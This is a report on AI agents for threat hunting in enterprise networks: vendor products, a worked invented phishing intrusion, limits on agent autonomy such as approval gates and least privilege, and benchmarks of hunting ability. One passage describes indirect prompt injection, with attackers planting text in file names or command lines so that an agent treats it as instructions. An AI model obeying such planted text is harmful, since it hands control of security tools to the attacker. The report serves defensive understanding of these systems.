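# Threat-hunting AI agents in enterprise networks: scope, limits on autonomy and oversight

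## Threat hunting, and what changes when an agent leaves the mailbox

Threat hunting is the search for intruders in a computer network who have not triggered an alert. A hunter starts from a guess about what an attacker might be doing, works out what traces this would leave in the organisation's records, and searches for them. Software companies now sell AI agents that do parts of this work, and some security agents can also lock an account or cut a laptop off the network. Most of the earliest defensive agents had the much smaller job of sorting suspicious email, and the product names make it easy to underestimate how much the two jobs differ.

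### The records, and the people who read them

Computers, login systems, networks and cloud services keep activity records, which security staff call telemetry. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches this telemetry for attacks and responds to them. It does much of its searching in a security information and event management system (SIEM), the central store for the organisation's security telemetry.

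The telemetry comes from several places. On each laptop and server, endpoint detection and response software (EDR) records which programs started and which files they touched, and can isolate the machine from the network. The login system records who signed in, when, from which address and by what method. Cloud logs show who created, changed or read something on rented infrastructure. These product categories overlap. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview that puts all SIEM functions inside Defender, the company's security suite, which already includes EDR.

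The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It sorts them into tactics, which are goals such as obtaining credentials, and techniques, which are ways to reach those goals. One technique is password spraying, in which the attacker tries one or two common passwords against many accounts. Hunters use the catalogue as a shared vocabulary and, fairly often, as a list of things to look for.

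### Detection, triage and hunting

Password guessing shows how the three differ. *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026), Spcnet.it's article on a recent Microsoft launch, includes a simplified query that counts failed network logins for each account and source address in 15-minute windows. It then reports accounts with a count above 20 that also have a successful login. This query is a detection rule, a known pattern that a machine repeatedly checks against new records. A match raises an alert.

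The next step is triage, in which an analyst or an agent decides whether the alert is a real threat or a false alarm. An attacker may have guessed the password on the thirtieth try, or a backup script may have kept using an expired password until someone fixed it.

Now suppose the attacker tries a single password against 5,000 accounts. The rule counts failures per account, and each account has only one, far short of 20, so the rule raises no alert for anyone to triage. A hunter who suspects password spraying would group the same records by source address and count how many different accounts each address failed against. If the attacker has spread the attempts over hundreds of addresses, that count stays low too, and the hunter has to try another grouping, such as the client software behind the failed logins. Defender has a separate alert for password spraying that covers this gap, but a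 patient attacker can stay under any rule's threshold.

*Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, describes human threat hunting as writing queries, refining hypotheses and correlating results across datasets, which can take days or even weeks. Many hunts end with nothing found, but that is still a result if someone recorded what they searched. Microsoft runs a paid service in which its experts hunt in customers' networks, and since October 2025 it has given those customers a summary of nearly every hunt, whether or not it confirmed a threat. The hunt definition is the written instruction at the start of a hunt, and it sets out the hypothesis, the data to search, what counts as normal and when to stop.

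### What makes the software an agent

SOCs have for years automated parts of their work with playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps. A playbook for the spraying case could regroup the failures by address if its author had included that step. It would then stop or run the next step, regardless of what the regrouping showed.

An agent is a language model given a question and the means to run searches. It writes a query, reads the results, and uses them to choose the next query. If no address stands out in the counts, it can check the client software, and if it finds an odd client, it can pull every successful login from that client over the following day. Nobody has to write these branches beforehand. Unlike a playbook, though, an agent may take different routes in two runs on the same question.

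In the documentation for its triage agent, Microsoft draws much the same contrast between predefined workflows that people must configure and maintain and an agent that reasons over the evidence. In marketing its newest product, however, the company also uses "playbook" for the routines that coordinate its agents. This report uses the word in its older sense, to mean a predefined workflow.

### The mailbox agent

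Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent is a good example of the early kind. When an employee presses the report button in Outlook, Defender creates an alert titled "Email reported by user as malware or phish", and the agent examines the message. It closes the alert if it judges the report a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. The agent has one trigger, uses one kind of data and makes one kind of judgment, which is whether an email is phishing. Analysts can correct that judgment in plain language, and the agent can store the correction as a lesson, but the correction must also classify the email as phishing or not phishing.

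The agent depends completely on its trigger, so a setup mistake can leave it idle. Graewer (2026) warns of one such mistake in *Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR*, a post on Microsoft's community forum. Defender has a built-in rule that can close user-reported emails automatically. If an organisation leaves that rule on, the agent's queue is empty, and the team is left wondering why nothing happens.

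The agent seems to do well on its narrow task, though the figures come from the vendor. Microsoft reported that it identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts and saves one customer, St. Luke's, nearly 200 hours a month. According to cristinadagamah, the first figure is a comparison with human analysts working alone. Both figures measure throughput. They don't show the agent's recall (the share of real malicious emails it finds) or its precision (the share of its findings that are real).

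If the verdict is right and the email did carry a malicious attachment, the SOC still has more to find out. EDR records would show whether the recipient opened the file before reporting it, whether it ran, and what it started. If the message led someone to give up a password, the login records show whether anyone has used it since, and from where. To learn what the stolen account can reach, an analyst needs the account's permissions and the cloud logs. None of this information is in the email, and for email alerts the agent can access data only from Defender's email product.

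Some phishing leaves little evidence in the message itself. In device code phishing, the attacker starts a login on their own device and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code on the genuine login page, which signs the attacker in. The message doesn't need to contain malware or link to a fake website, and the best evidence is an unusual entry in the login records. These attacks can also be very fast. According to Microsoft (2026), a campaign that used EvilTokens, a rented kit for device code phishing, took about fourteen days a year ago, while comparable recent activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

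### Four things that grow

An agent that works outside the mailbox may read more data, search a longer period, work on a more open-ended question, and be able to take more actions.

The most obvious change is that the agent has more data. Microsoft has been opening more of it to hunting queries: detailed login tables left preview in February 2026, and tables of cloud audit records and cloud processes followed in June. This lets the agent follow an attacker from the email to the laptop to the cloud account. It also exposes the agent to far more text that outsiders wrote, such as file names and command lines. That increases the risk of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in the data and the AI system treats it as an instruction. Query results can also be too large to return in full. When a result exceeds 64 megabytes, Defender's search page returns as much as fits, with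 a notice that the results are partial. An agent that overlooks the notice may treat them as complete.

Triage mostly concerns the hours around one alert. A hunt may have to go back months, because an intruder who has raised no alert could have arrived at any time, but it can go back only as far as the data has been kept. The preview Microsoft announced in November 2026 includes 90 days of built-in storage for Defender data, so an organisation that relies on it alone cannot search in December for the login that let an intruder in during August.

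Openness is harder to measure. "Is this email malicious?" has two possible answers. "Which accounts did the sender get into?" has many, but the search has a starting point. "Is anyone in the network who should not be?" has no natural end, so somebody must decide when the agent has looked enough. The most open-ended agents form their own hypotheses. One of them, Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, runs continuously without an analyst starting it. Microsoft has put its precision above 85% over several months and thousands of alerts. That figure is useful to a team worried about false alarms, but it does not measure how many threats the agent missed, which is a hunter's main concern.

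Even the mailbox agent can take an action that matters, because an analyst may never look at an alert it closes as a false alarm. Containment goes further. It means limiting an intruder by isolating a machine, disabling an account or ending a login session. Isolating the wrong laptop disrupts one person's work for an afternoon, but disabling the wrong service account can stop a payroll run. The number of systems and people that a wrong or hijacked action can affect is called its blast radius. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person to accept or reject the action.

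An organisation can widen these four separately because different controls govern them. Read permissions set the data, retention and the time limits in each query set the period, the hunt definition sets the question, and write permissions together with approval gates set the actions. Existing products combine them differently. Microsoft's Security Analyst Agent pulls up to about 100 megabytes of records from across Defender and the company's SIEM, Sentinel, and explores hypotheses as it goes, but it generally does not lock accounts or isolate parts of the network on its own. The German trade article *Microsoft Defender KI-Agent, Cybersicherheit-Automation* makes this distinction and is mildly critical of the word "autonomous". Defender's automatic attack disruption has no open question to pursue, but it can take drastic action. Since May 2026 it can, in preview, isolate a compromised device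 without waiting for anyone, but only on a high-confidence finding, only for devices in that incident and only for a limited time.

Careless setup can undo the separation between controls. An agent that uses an employee's account can read and do everything that account allows. This is the main argument for giving the agent its own account, called an agent identity, and for least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs.

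### Microsoft's path from phishing to identity and cloud alerts

Microsoft introduced the Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 and released the finished, supported version that November. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that it would rename the same agent the Security Alert Triage Agent and extend it to alerts about identities (accounts and logins) and cloud systems. Customers who already had the agent only needed to switch on the new alert types and grant the permissions for them.

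Most of the additions are cloud alerts. Microsoft lists more than fifty, nearly all about containers, the small packages in which cloud software runs. The three identity alerts cover a password spray, an account compromised after one, and a mailbox rule of the kind that fraudsters set up to hide their correspondence. Both groups were still in preview in May 2026, and Graewer advised in April against planning production work around them yet.

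In late July Microsoft launched Project Perception, a system of cooperating security agents, with a preview from 3 August, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. On 17 November the company dropped "Project" from the name and made the system generally available. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, counts four defensive agents in the release. One is a Triage Agent that, by Microsoft's figures, can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. Spcnet.it traces that number to a Microsoft analysis of roughly 8 million real alerts and warns that it is an average, which a particular customer may not see. The figure also measures coverage rather than accuracy, so an agent could reach a verdict on 80% of a queue and get many of those verdicts wrong.

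Microsoft sells Perception separately from Security Copilot, which includes the older triage agent, so the November release does not by itself move that agent's identity and cloud alerts out of preview.

| Agent | What starts it | Release status |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing Triage Agent (email alerts) | An employee reports an email | Generally available since November 2025 |
| Security Alert Triage Agent (identity and cloud alerts) | Defender creates a supported alert | Preview as of May 2026 |
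| Perception Triage Agent | An alert | Generally available since November 2026 |
| Perception Attack Investigation Agent | A confirmed threat | Generally available since November 2026 |

On the four dimensions, the move from phishing to identity and cloud alerts is smaller than it looks. The agent handles more data, but it still decides whether an alert is real and either closes it or leaves it open for a person. Most importantly, it still starts only when Defender creates an alert, so it does not hunt. If a password spray is slow enough to trip no rule, the Security Alert Triage Agent never runs, however well it judges sprays. The same would be true of an agent that covered 100% of the queue, since the queue contains only what a rule has flagged or an employee has reported.

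The Attack Investigation Agent is harder to classify. It needs a confirmed threat to start from, which it follows across laptops, accounts, email and cloud systems. It takes in relevant activity that raised no alert, reconstructs the timeline and recommends a response, such as containing an account. Threat hunters do much of the same work, but by definition they start without a confirmed threat.

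Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* names four defensive agents as generally available, but none is a hunting agent. Three Microsoft agents that come closer entered preview between December 2025 and March 2026: the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, the Security Analyst Agent, and a Threat Hunting Agent that, according to Microsoft, turns an analyst's plain-language questions into guided hunts. Microsoft had planned to make the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent generally available in July 2026, but by April Graewer gave the target as late 2026.

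## How an agent runs a hunt across systems

*The PEAK Threat Hunting Framework*, a guide from the SIEM software maker Splunk, divides a hunt into preparation, execution and action. The guide is written for human hunters and says that hunting requires imagination beyond current technology. But an agent that does most of the work still goes through much the same steps in the same order, and it can make most of the same mistakes.

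### An intrusion with no alert

In this invented example, Dana pays suppliers for a manufacturer with 2,000 employees. At 09:12 on Tuesday 3 November, she receives an email with a link to a "shared invoice", and at 09:14 she clicks it. The page behind the link passes everything she types, including the code from her phone, to the company's real login page. It keeps a copy of her password and of the session token, the data a browser sends to show that it has already logged in. At 09:15 the login system records a successful login from a server the attacker rents.

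The attacker now has Dana's session. At 09:40 they create a mailbox rule that moves any message containing "invoice" or "payment" to a folder she never opens. At 10:05 they approve, in her name, a cloud app called PDF Sync that can read her mail and files, even after she changes her password. Nine days later, at 22:47 on 12 November, they use her password to connect to the company's VPN, the gateway staff use to reach the internal network from home, and log in to a file server.

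None of this matches a detection rule. On Monday 16 November the SOC starts a hunt.

### Choosing a hypothesis

Nobody in the SOC has heard of Dana's email, so the hunt has to start from a guess that the records could prove wrong. Splunk gives the example "A threat actor may be exfiltrating sensitive financial data using DNS tunneling." This is a hypothesis rather than just a topic, like "data exfiltration", because it names the data and the method (hiding stolen data in the lookups that computers make to find websites).

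Suppose an analyst has read about invoice fraud at other manufacturers. The analyst might hypothesize that in the past 30 days an intruder has used a stolen login session to read an employee's mail and has created a mailbox rule to hide the replies. Mailbox rules are a good place to start because people create few of them and each one leaves a clear record, whereas suspicious emails arrive by the thousand. The hunt therefore starts with the rule and looks for related events before and after its creation.

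Agents can generate many hypotheses. Simbian, a security vendor, sells an agent that draws them from the customer's business context, threat intelligence and the intrusion paths that Simbian's attack-simulation agent has verified, according to Help Net Security's *Simbian adds AI threat hunting agent to expand autonomous SecOps platform*. A person still has to decide which hypotheses are worth investigating, because the logs don't show business plans such as an upcoming payment for a new factory. When a hypothesis fails, it is usually because it is too vague. An agent sent to look for "suspicious email activity" will always find some, so no result could disprove the hypothesis.

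### Writing the hunt definition

Splunk breaks a hypothesis down into the behaviour, its location in the network, the evidence it would leave and, optionally, the actor. Jack Naglieri, chief executive of the security vendor Panther, describes a similar document for agents in a column for SC Media, which he calls a "hunting scope". He puts more weight on what is normal in the particular organisation and how to tell risky activity from routine activity. A hunt definition for the invented company needs both Splunk's elements and Naglieri's detail about the organisation.

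| Part | Text for this hunt |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | An intruder has used a stolen session to read an employee's mail and has hidden the replies with a mailbox rule |
| Where to look | All 2,000 mailboxes, finance staff first |
| Data | Mailbox changes, logins, emails and link clicks, app permissions, server logins, VPN connections |
| Period | 17 October to 16 November |
| Normal | Rules that sort newsletters; logins from addresses the same account used between 18 August and 16 October |
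| Stop | When every suspicious rule has a verdict, or after 90 minutes, with a list of what remains open |
| Escalate at once | Any sign that an intruder still has access |

The comparison period in the "normal" row ends well before the hunt. If it ran up to the day of the hunt, the attacker's server would have been in Dana's login history for almost two weeks, and the agent would treat it as familiar. The period lasts 60 days, in the middle of the 30 to 90 days that Splunk suggests for most sources. It starts exactly 90 days before the hunt, which is as far back as the built-in storage in Microsoft's preview goes.

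An agent can draft most of this, but people who know the business should check what it treats as normal, and they have to decide when the hunt stops. Splunk warns human hunters about drifting out of scope and suggests a time limit, such as three days. Interesting leads outside the hunt's scope go on a list for later hunts.

### Finding which data exist

The agent needs to know what data it can search before it looks for the intruder. Microsoft's list of tables that its Threat Hunting Agent supports includes emails, link clicks, logins, cloud app activity, audit records and logins to individual machines. Those tables cover nearly all of Dana's case, but a table can be empty if the organisation has never connected its source.

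At the invented company, the VPN writes its log to its own disk, keeps it for 14 days and sends nothing to the SIEM. A search of the SIEM for VPN connections returns zero rows, as would a search of a complete log if nobody had connected. The agent can tell the two apart by first counting all the rows in each source for each day. A source with no rows, or with a sudden drop, is a gap. Someone in the SOC then decides whether to get the missing log from the network team. In this case they have until 26 November, when the VPN overwrites the entry they need.

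In some products, the agent alone chooses which of the available tables to query. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent does this. For each candidate table, a language model receives the incident details, the table's columns and a short description of its contents. It then decides whether to query the table and how far back to search. Across about 10,300 incidents, the agent chose a median of six tables. If it omits the only table that contains evidence of the intruder, no later step will detect the omission.

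### Querying several systems

To connect two events in different systems, a query needs a value that appears in both, such as an account name, a network address or a login session identifier. The fictional company's cloud records attach a session identifier to every action, which makes such connections much easier. Five queries are enough to connect the events in this case.

| Events linked | The query in plain words | Shared value |
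|---|---|---|
| Mailbox rule and login | Which login session created this rule, and from what address? | Session identifier |
| Login and phishing message | Did Dana click a link in an email in the hour before that session began, and who sent it? | Account, time |
| Login and app permission | Which cloud apps did anyone approve during that session? | Session identifier |
| Login and file server | Which servers has Dana's account reached since 3 November that it had not reached in the 60 days before? | Account |
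| File server and attacker's address | Who held this internal address on the VPN at 22:47 on 12 November, and where did they connect from? | Internal address, time |

The session identifier is the strongest of these links because it shows that the mailbox rule was made and PDF Sync was approved in the same session. Matching an account and a time is much weaker evidence, because Dana clicks on links all day. Matching the account alone is weaker still, since Dana is allowed to use the file server. Once the agent has the sender and the attacker's address, it should also search for other victims. Here it finds that 41 people received the message and three clicked, but only Dana logged in.

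Each of the five queries joins records from different places. Microsoft's Threat Hunting Agent fully supports simple and medium queries, but Microsoft recommends that users check the accuracy of those that combine joins with filtering and aggregation. A bad join often produces no error. If the cloud records list Dana by her email address and the file server lists her by a short Windows name, a query that matches the two exactly returns nothing, and the agent may conclude that she never accessed the server. Microsoft has a feature in preview that puts records into a standard form as they arrive, which should make such mismatches rarer.

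Mismatched time zones can hide an event or, worse, lead the agent to blame the wrong person. VPNs reuse internal addresses, so if the file server records universal time and the VPN records local time, the agent may look up the right address at the wrong hour and identify a different user. Splunk advises converting all timestamps to universal time before the analysis begins. The agent writes and orders the queries, but an analyst should review any join that supports an accusation.

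### Filtering out the ordinary

Employees at the invented company created 212 mailbox rules in the 30 days. Of these, 19 delete messages, mark them as read or move them somewhere obscure. For three of the 19, the owner's account had logged in from an unfamiliar address in the 24 hours before the rule was created, and three cases are few enough that the agent can investigate each one.

Commercial hunts start from far larger numbers. Dropzone AI, a vendor of security agents, reports that its AI Threat Hunter reduced 464,000 events to 9 fully investigated findings in one real hunt, according to Help Net Security's *Dropzone AI releases autonomous Threat Hunting agent for continuous SOC detection*. The vendor's figures show that the agent can reduce events to a number people can review, but not how many of the nine findings were malicious or whether any of the remaining events were.

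Microsoft's continuous agent relies more on summarising. It groups frequent, repetitive events and leaves rarer ones unchanged, which cut the median incident from 3,456 rows to 887 in Freitas and Gharib's sample. This preserves evidence of a single mailbox rule well. It may lose evidence about an app that reads thousands of messages, because the summary keeps hourly counts and a few sample values, which might not include the one revealing message.

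In another design, the language model receives only the traffic that earlier filters rank as high priority. Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*, train a statistical model on a sample of harmless network traffic to score how unusual later traffic is. A second model, which learns by trial and error, helps to rank the traffic. This filtering saves computing and reduces the risk that the language model invents things. But nobody running a real network can be certain that the sample was harmless, and the first model may score an intruder's traffic as normal if the intruder was already present during training.

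The filter most likely to hide Dana's attacker is one that removes every login that passed the second-factor check. Many analysts would approve it because such logins are usually legitimate, but the attacker's login also passed, since the phishing page relayed the code from Dana's phone. Permanent filters carry the same risk for longer. Dropzone's product has a "context memory" that screens out activity known to be benign in a customer's environment, and one wrong entry in such a memory could hide an intruder from every later hunt. An agent can reasonably choose temporary filters if it logs each one with a count of what it removed. Dropzone says its agent logs its steps and the reasons for them. A person should approve permanent filters and occasionally review a sample of what they remove.

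### Investigating what remains

Of the three remaining cases, one belongs to a sales manager who was at a trade fair in Lisbon, another to an assistant whose new phone uses a different network, and the third to Dana. To tell them apart, the agent has to look as hard for evidence of an innocent explanation as for evidence of an attack.

Freitas and Gharib built this into their agent. It first lists possible explanations, which can include ordinary administrative work, and turns them into tasks. Each task specifies the accounts or machines to examine, the hypothesis to test and the evidence that would strengthen or weaken it. When the agent gathers that evidence, it leaves out rows that are themselves alerts, because an earlier alert on an account could otherwise be treated as proof of wrongdoing. A second round of tasks examines the original accounts in more depth or extends to new ones found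 in the first round.

In Dana's case, the session identifier links the mailbox rule and the app permission to the login. The file server access is less clear. She hadn't used the server for 60 days, but an auditor may have asked her for old invoices. At 22:51, four minutes after the login, an account copied 40 gigabytes off the same server. This was the backup, and one more query shows that the same account has copied about as much at 22:51 every night since August. Without that query, a language model could easily write a fluent but false report that the attacker stole the data.

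So the copy was a coincidence, and the login could still be one too. The agent can't tell from the data it has. An analyst obtains the VPN log, which shows that the connection came from the attacker's rented server. The analyst also asks Dana whether she approved PDF Sync, by phone because the attacker reads her email. Until that evidence arrives, the agent should mark the link to the file server as inferred, even if this makes its account of the attack less neat.

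### Reporting findings and gaps

The SOC should act without waiting for the report, because PDF Sync is still reading Dana's mail. Splunk advises hunters to pass likely or confirmed malicious activity to the response team immediately. The report, written afterwards, should give the hypothesis and the verdict on it, the queries, the evidence for each link and any questions the hunt left unanswered.

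It should also list any data the hunt lacked. In this case, the VPN log was missing from the SIEM, and the VPN accepted a password without a second factor. Splunk wants hunters to report gaps like these. It regards the resulting improvements as the main purpose of hunting and new incidents as a by-product. A hunt can reveal both problems even if it finds no intruder.

A clean report is dangerous when the data behind it is incomplete. Google's hunting agent ends each hunt with one of three verdicts: "Substantial Evidence", "Evidence Found" or "Threat Not Found". Google Cloud's *Threat Hunt agent overview* defines the last as no evidence of the threat behaviour, which does not rule out a threat. If the invented company had run a hunt for suspicious VPN connections, the agent could have returned that verdict after searching an empty table. A person has to read the verdict together with the list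 of sources and dates, and decide whether the search was good enough to settle the question.

Records of a hunt can also disappear. Microsoft notes in the documentation for its Threat Hunting Agent that starting a new session deletes the chat history, so an analyst who wants to repeat or defend the hunt must save the queries and results first.

### Turning findings into detection rules

After a hunt finds something, a rule may be able to detect it the next time. Splunk ranks the possible outputs of a hunt by how little human attention they need, with automatic rules at the top, followed by custom analysis code, dashboards, and periodic reports.

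The counts from the filtering step help a SOC choose between an alert and a weekly list. A detection rule that flags mail-hiding rules created soon after a login from an unfamiliar address would have raised three alerts in 30 days, one of them real, which most SOCs could handle. Flagging every mail-hiding rule would have raised 19 alerts, which might work better as a weekly list. An agent can write the detection rule and run it against old records to get these numbers, but a person should decide whether to switch it on, because the SOC has to deal with the false alarms.

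The common mistake is to write a rule that is too specific to the case. A rule that looks for PDF Sync, or for one rented server, stops working when the attacker changes the name or rents another server. Several vendors now automate rule writing. Simbian feeds hunt results into new rules, and one of the agents in Microsoft Perception helps write them, as Business Standard reported in November. Microsoft's continuous agent instead raises a one-off alert for each finding, and Freitas and Gharib list turning findings into lasting detection logic as future work.

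### Three ways to divide the work

The products divide these steps between agent and person in different ways.

| Product | What starts a hunt | Where the hypothesis comes from | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Hunting Agent | An analyst's question | The analyst, with suggestions from the agent | An answer, the query and its results |
| Google Threat Hunt Agent | A person picks a threat and a period | The person's choice, which the agent breaks into smaller questions | A case with a verdict and the steps |
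| Dropzone AI Threat Hunter | A person runs or schedules a hunt pack | The pack | Findings ranked as urgent, notable or informational |
| Microsoft Dynamic Threat Detection Agent | An existing incident with high priority or other warning signs | The agent | A new alert, if it finds something the incident missed |

With Microsoft's Threat Hunting Agent, still in preview, the analyst leads the hunt by asking questions in ordinary language. They might ask which mailboxes gained a rule that hides messages and, after seeing the answer, ask where each owner had logged in from. The agent writes and runs each query, shows it in the editor and can explain how it built it. It also suggests next questions and sometimes an action, but a person has to complete a form before the action takes effect. Microsoft advises users to ask one thing at a time and to be precise, because "logins" could mean logins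 to devices or to the cloud.

This gives a person many chances to catch a bad join or a coincidence mistaken for a link, but it also makes the hunt depend on that person's persistence. An analyst who finds the mailbox rule at the end of the day may delete it and go home without investigating the file server.

To start a hunt with Google's agent, which is in preview, an analyst selects an attacker group, campaign, piece of malware, tool or ATT&CK technique. The analyst also sets the period to search, which is seven days by default and 30 at most. The agent then works alone, typically for 60 to 90 minutes. Afterwards, the analyst can open each step to see the exact query and the number of events it found. During the preview, Google Cloud limits customers to two hunts at once and five a day.

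The fixed question and period make such a hunt easy to audit, but a careless choice at the start can make it fail. On 16 November, the default window would have reached back only to 9 November. The agent would have missed the email, the stolen session, the mailbox rule and the app permission, and seen only the file-server login, which looks harmless by itself.

Dropzone sells ready-made hunt definitions. When the product became generally available in July 2026, it had more than 270 packs, each with 5 to 10 hunts that run together in about one to two hours, according to Help Net Security's *Dropzone AI turns threat hunting into a routine SOC operation*. The packs cover abuse of cloud-app permissions, among other areas, so a hunt could have reached Dana's case through PDF Sync. Customers may have to wait to test their own ideas. The March announcement said they could describe a custom objective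 and the agent would build a pack for it, but in July custom hypotheses were listed as planned for the second half of the year.

Dropzone's estimate of the human work it replaces has also changed. In March the company said a manual hunt could take up to 40 hours, and in July it said 10 to 20. It did not explain in either announcement how it arrived at its number. The figures don't directly contradict each other, because the first is a maximum and the second a range, but a buyer who uses the March figure will calculate savings two to four times as large as with the July one.

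*Announcing public preview* (scottfreitas, 2026) describes Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which runs continuously and can form hypotheses such as "Was this account compromised via phishing from this IP?" Investigating one incident takes a median of 28 minutes and costs $2.04 in language-model processing, which makes it practical to run the agent at all hours. The agent raises a new alert in about 15% of incidents. A person usually first sees its work when that alert appears in the queue, and Microsoft tells users to check the summary and recommended actions for accuracy.

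The agent starts from an incident that Defender has already created and looks for the parts of the attack that the existing alerts missed. "Continuous" is therefore a little misleading, because the agent does not search the network for anything odd. In Dana's case there is no incident, so the agent would never start.

Suppose instead that one of the other 40 recipients had reported the email, and that the resulting incident had ranked high enough for the agent to pick it up. Under the published design, its first round of searches could lead from the link in the email to Dana, who clicked it. The second could lead from Dana to her logins, the mailbox rule, PDF Sync and the file server, uncovering most of the case in under half an hour. The second round would also find the address of the attacker's server, but the agent has no third round to search for other accounts that had used it. Freitas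 and Gharib chose two rounds because one often missed important activity, while more than two quickly added noise and cost. The agent also collects all its data before it starts reasoning about them, so if a new question arises during the analysis, it can search only the rows it already has.

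## Testing whether an agent can hunt

Researchers can't score a hunt without knowing what the agent should have found. Nobody knows this for a live network, so they hide recorded or simulated attacks among ordinary records and count how many the agent finds. In April 2026, the best model in one test flagged under 4% of the malicious events. In July, the best model in another test earned 94% of the points. The July model was newer, but the testers had also told it far more beforehand, which probably explains more of the difference.

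### A hunt without a question

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) sets a task close to a real hunt. It uses public recordings of 106 real attack procedures. A simulator combines these into campaigns, shifts the times and disguises the names, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a recording it saw in training. In each run, the model gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no guiding questions or hints. It must write its own queries and submit the exact timestamp of every malicious event. Black Hat MEA, a security conference, reports in *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* that the agents did receive a threat briefing and were allowed 50 queries per run.

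Five models tried 26 campaigns, which covered all but one of the procedures. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no run of any model found them all. To pass, Chona and colleagues require at least 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which they regard as the minimum for an agent that works unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

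The 3.8% score is a better measure of whether an agent can establish the full extent of an attack than of whether it can detect an intruder. If an attacker's tool leaves 3,000 records and the agent flags 10 of them, it scores 0.3%, but an analyst who read those 10 would know that someone had broken in. The models did badly at establishing the full extent of an attack. Black Hat MEA reports that some also treated the hunt as finished and stopped before using their 50 queries, which is a serious fault in a hunter.

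The answer key comes from Sigma, a public library of detection rules, so the events labeled malicious are presumably ones that a known rule can match. An agent that found a subtler trace of the same attack might get no credit for it.

### Why the same model also scored 46%

The security vendor Simbian announced the benchmark with different numbers. Its press release covers 11 models and says that Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of attack evidence per tactic. The 11 models took part in a larger round of the same test, for which Black Hat MEA reports more than 880 runs. In that round, it reports, Claude Opus 4.6 had a coverage score of 0.46 and found 4.49% of the flags. The gap between 46% and 4% therefore reflects different measures rather than an improvement in the model.

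Simbian's release doesn't give the formula for coverage, but an average over tactics can easily be ten times as high as a count of events. Suppose an attack leaves 1,000 malicious events, with 10 from each of three tactics and 970 from a fourth, noisy one. An agent finds 6 of the 10 events for each small tactic and 20 of the 970 for the noisy one. Its average over the four tactics is 46%, but it has found only 3.8% of the events (38 of 1,000). These numbers are invented, but the real ones may well follow a similar pattern. Security Today (2026) puts the model's score on its strongest tactic at 63%, which fits with five tactics above the pass mark and an average a little below it.

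The 46% figure is the relevant one for a SOC that wants to know whether an agent would notice each stage of an attack. A response team has to find everything the attacker touched, so the event count is closer to what it needs.

MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the models in the larger round, where the model did not beat its predecessor. Simbian does not appear to have published scores for any newer models, so the April results are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

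Kumar is also the founder and chief executive of Simbian, which sells threat-hunting agents. In its release, Simbian argues that a model fails at defence without a "sophisticated harness", meaning the surrounding software that supplies context and controls the investigation. Simbian sells such software, so it had a commercial reason to design a test that bare models fail. That does not make the results wrong, and Chona and colleagues offer the full benchmark and the hunt records on request. But the release does not include a benchmark score for Simbian's own agent, the obvious comparison.

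### Ninety-four percent, with help

The July result comes from *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which used BOTS v1, a public Splunk contest in which players investigate a website defacement and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. The contest has 31 scored questions worth a total of 10,300 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points.

The questions give the agent much of what a hunter would have to find out. An agent asked which address an attacker used already knows that there was an attacker and roughly what to search for. After a wrong answer it gets a hint, which lowers its score but also narrows the search. For 23 of the 31 questions, Kassianik and colleagues also gave the agent earlier questions and answers from the case, as the contest's sequence requires. They describe the resulting task as closer to follow-up analysis than to reconstructing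 an incident from scratch.

The contest data have also been public since 2017, so models may have been trained on the answers. To check, Kassianik and colleagues removed all tools, including log access, and asked the questions again.

| Model | With tools | No tools, earlier answers supplied | No tools, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% |
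| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any log records. GPT-5.6 Terra's 92.1% is arguably more impressive because the model scored so low without the logs. A low score in the last column could mean that a model couldn't recover the answers or that it tends not to guess, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The BOTS result is therefore decent evidence that a good model can answer a specific question from security records, but weak evidence about whether it can hunt.

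Other question-based tests have the same limit. Models score lower on *ExCyTIn-Bench*, which asks them about attacks in a Microsoft cloud environment, with a best score of 0.606 out of 1. Multiple-choice exams resemble a hunt even less. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticizes CyberSOCEval, Meta's exam of this kind, for involving no follow-up questions and no search for log sources.

### What extra spending buys

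Kassianik and colleagues also compared defence, measured by BOTS, with attack, measured by Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. They rescored the finished runs as if each had stopped after spending $0.80, then compared the results with the full scores. Spending beyond $0.80 raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4% on Cybench, but only from 91.3% to 93.9% on BOTS. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3 points on Cybench and none on BOTS. A fresh run that doubled the spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question added only 0.9 points to its BOTS score.

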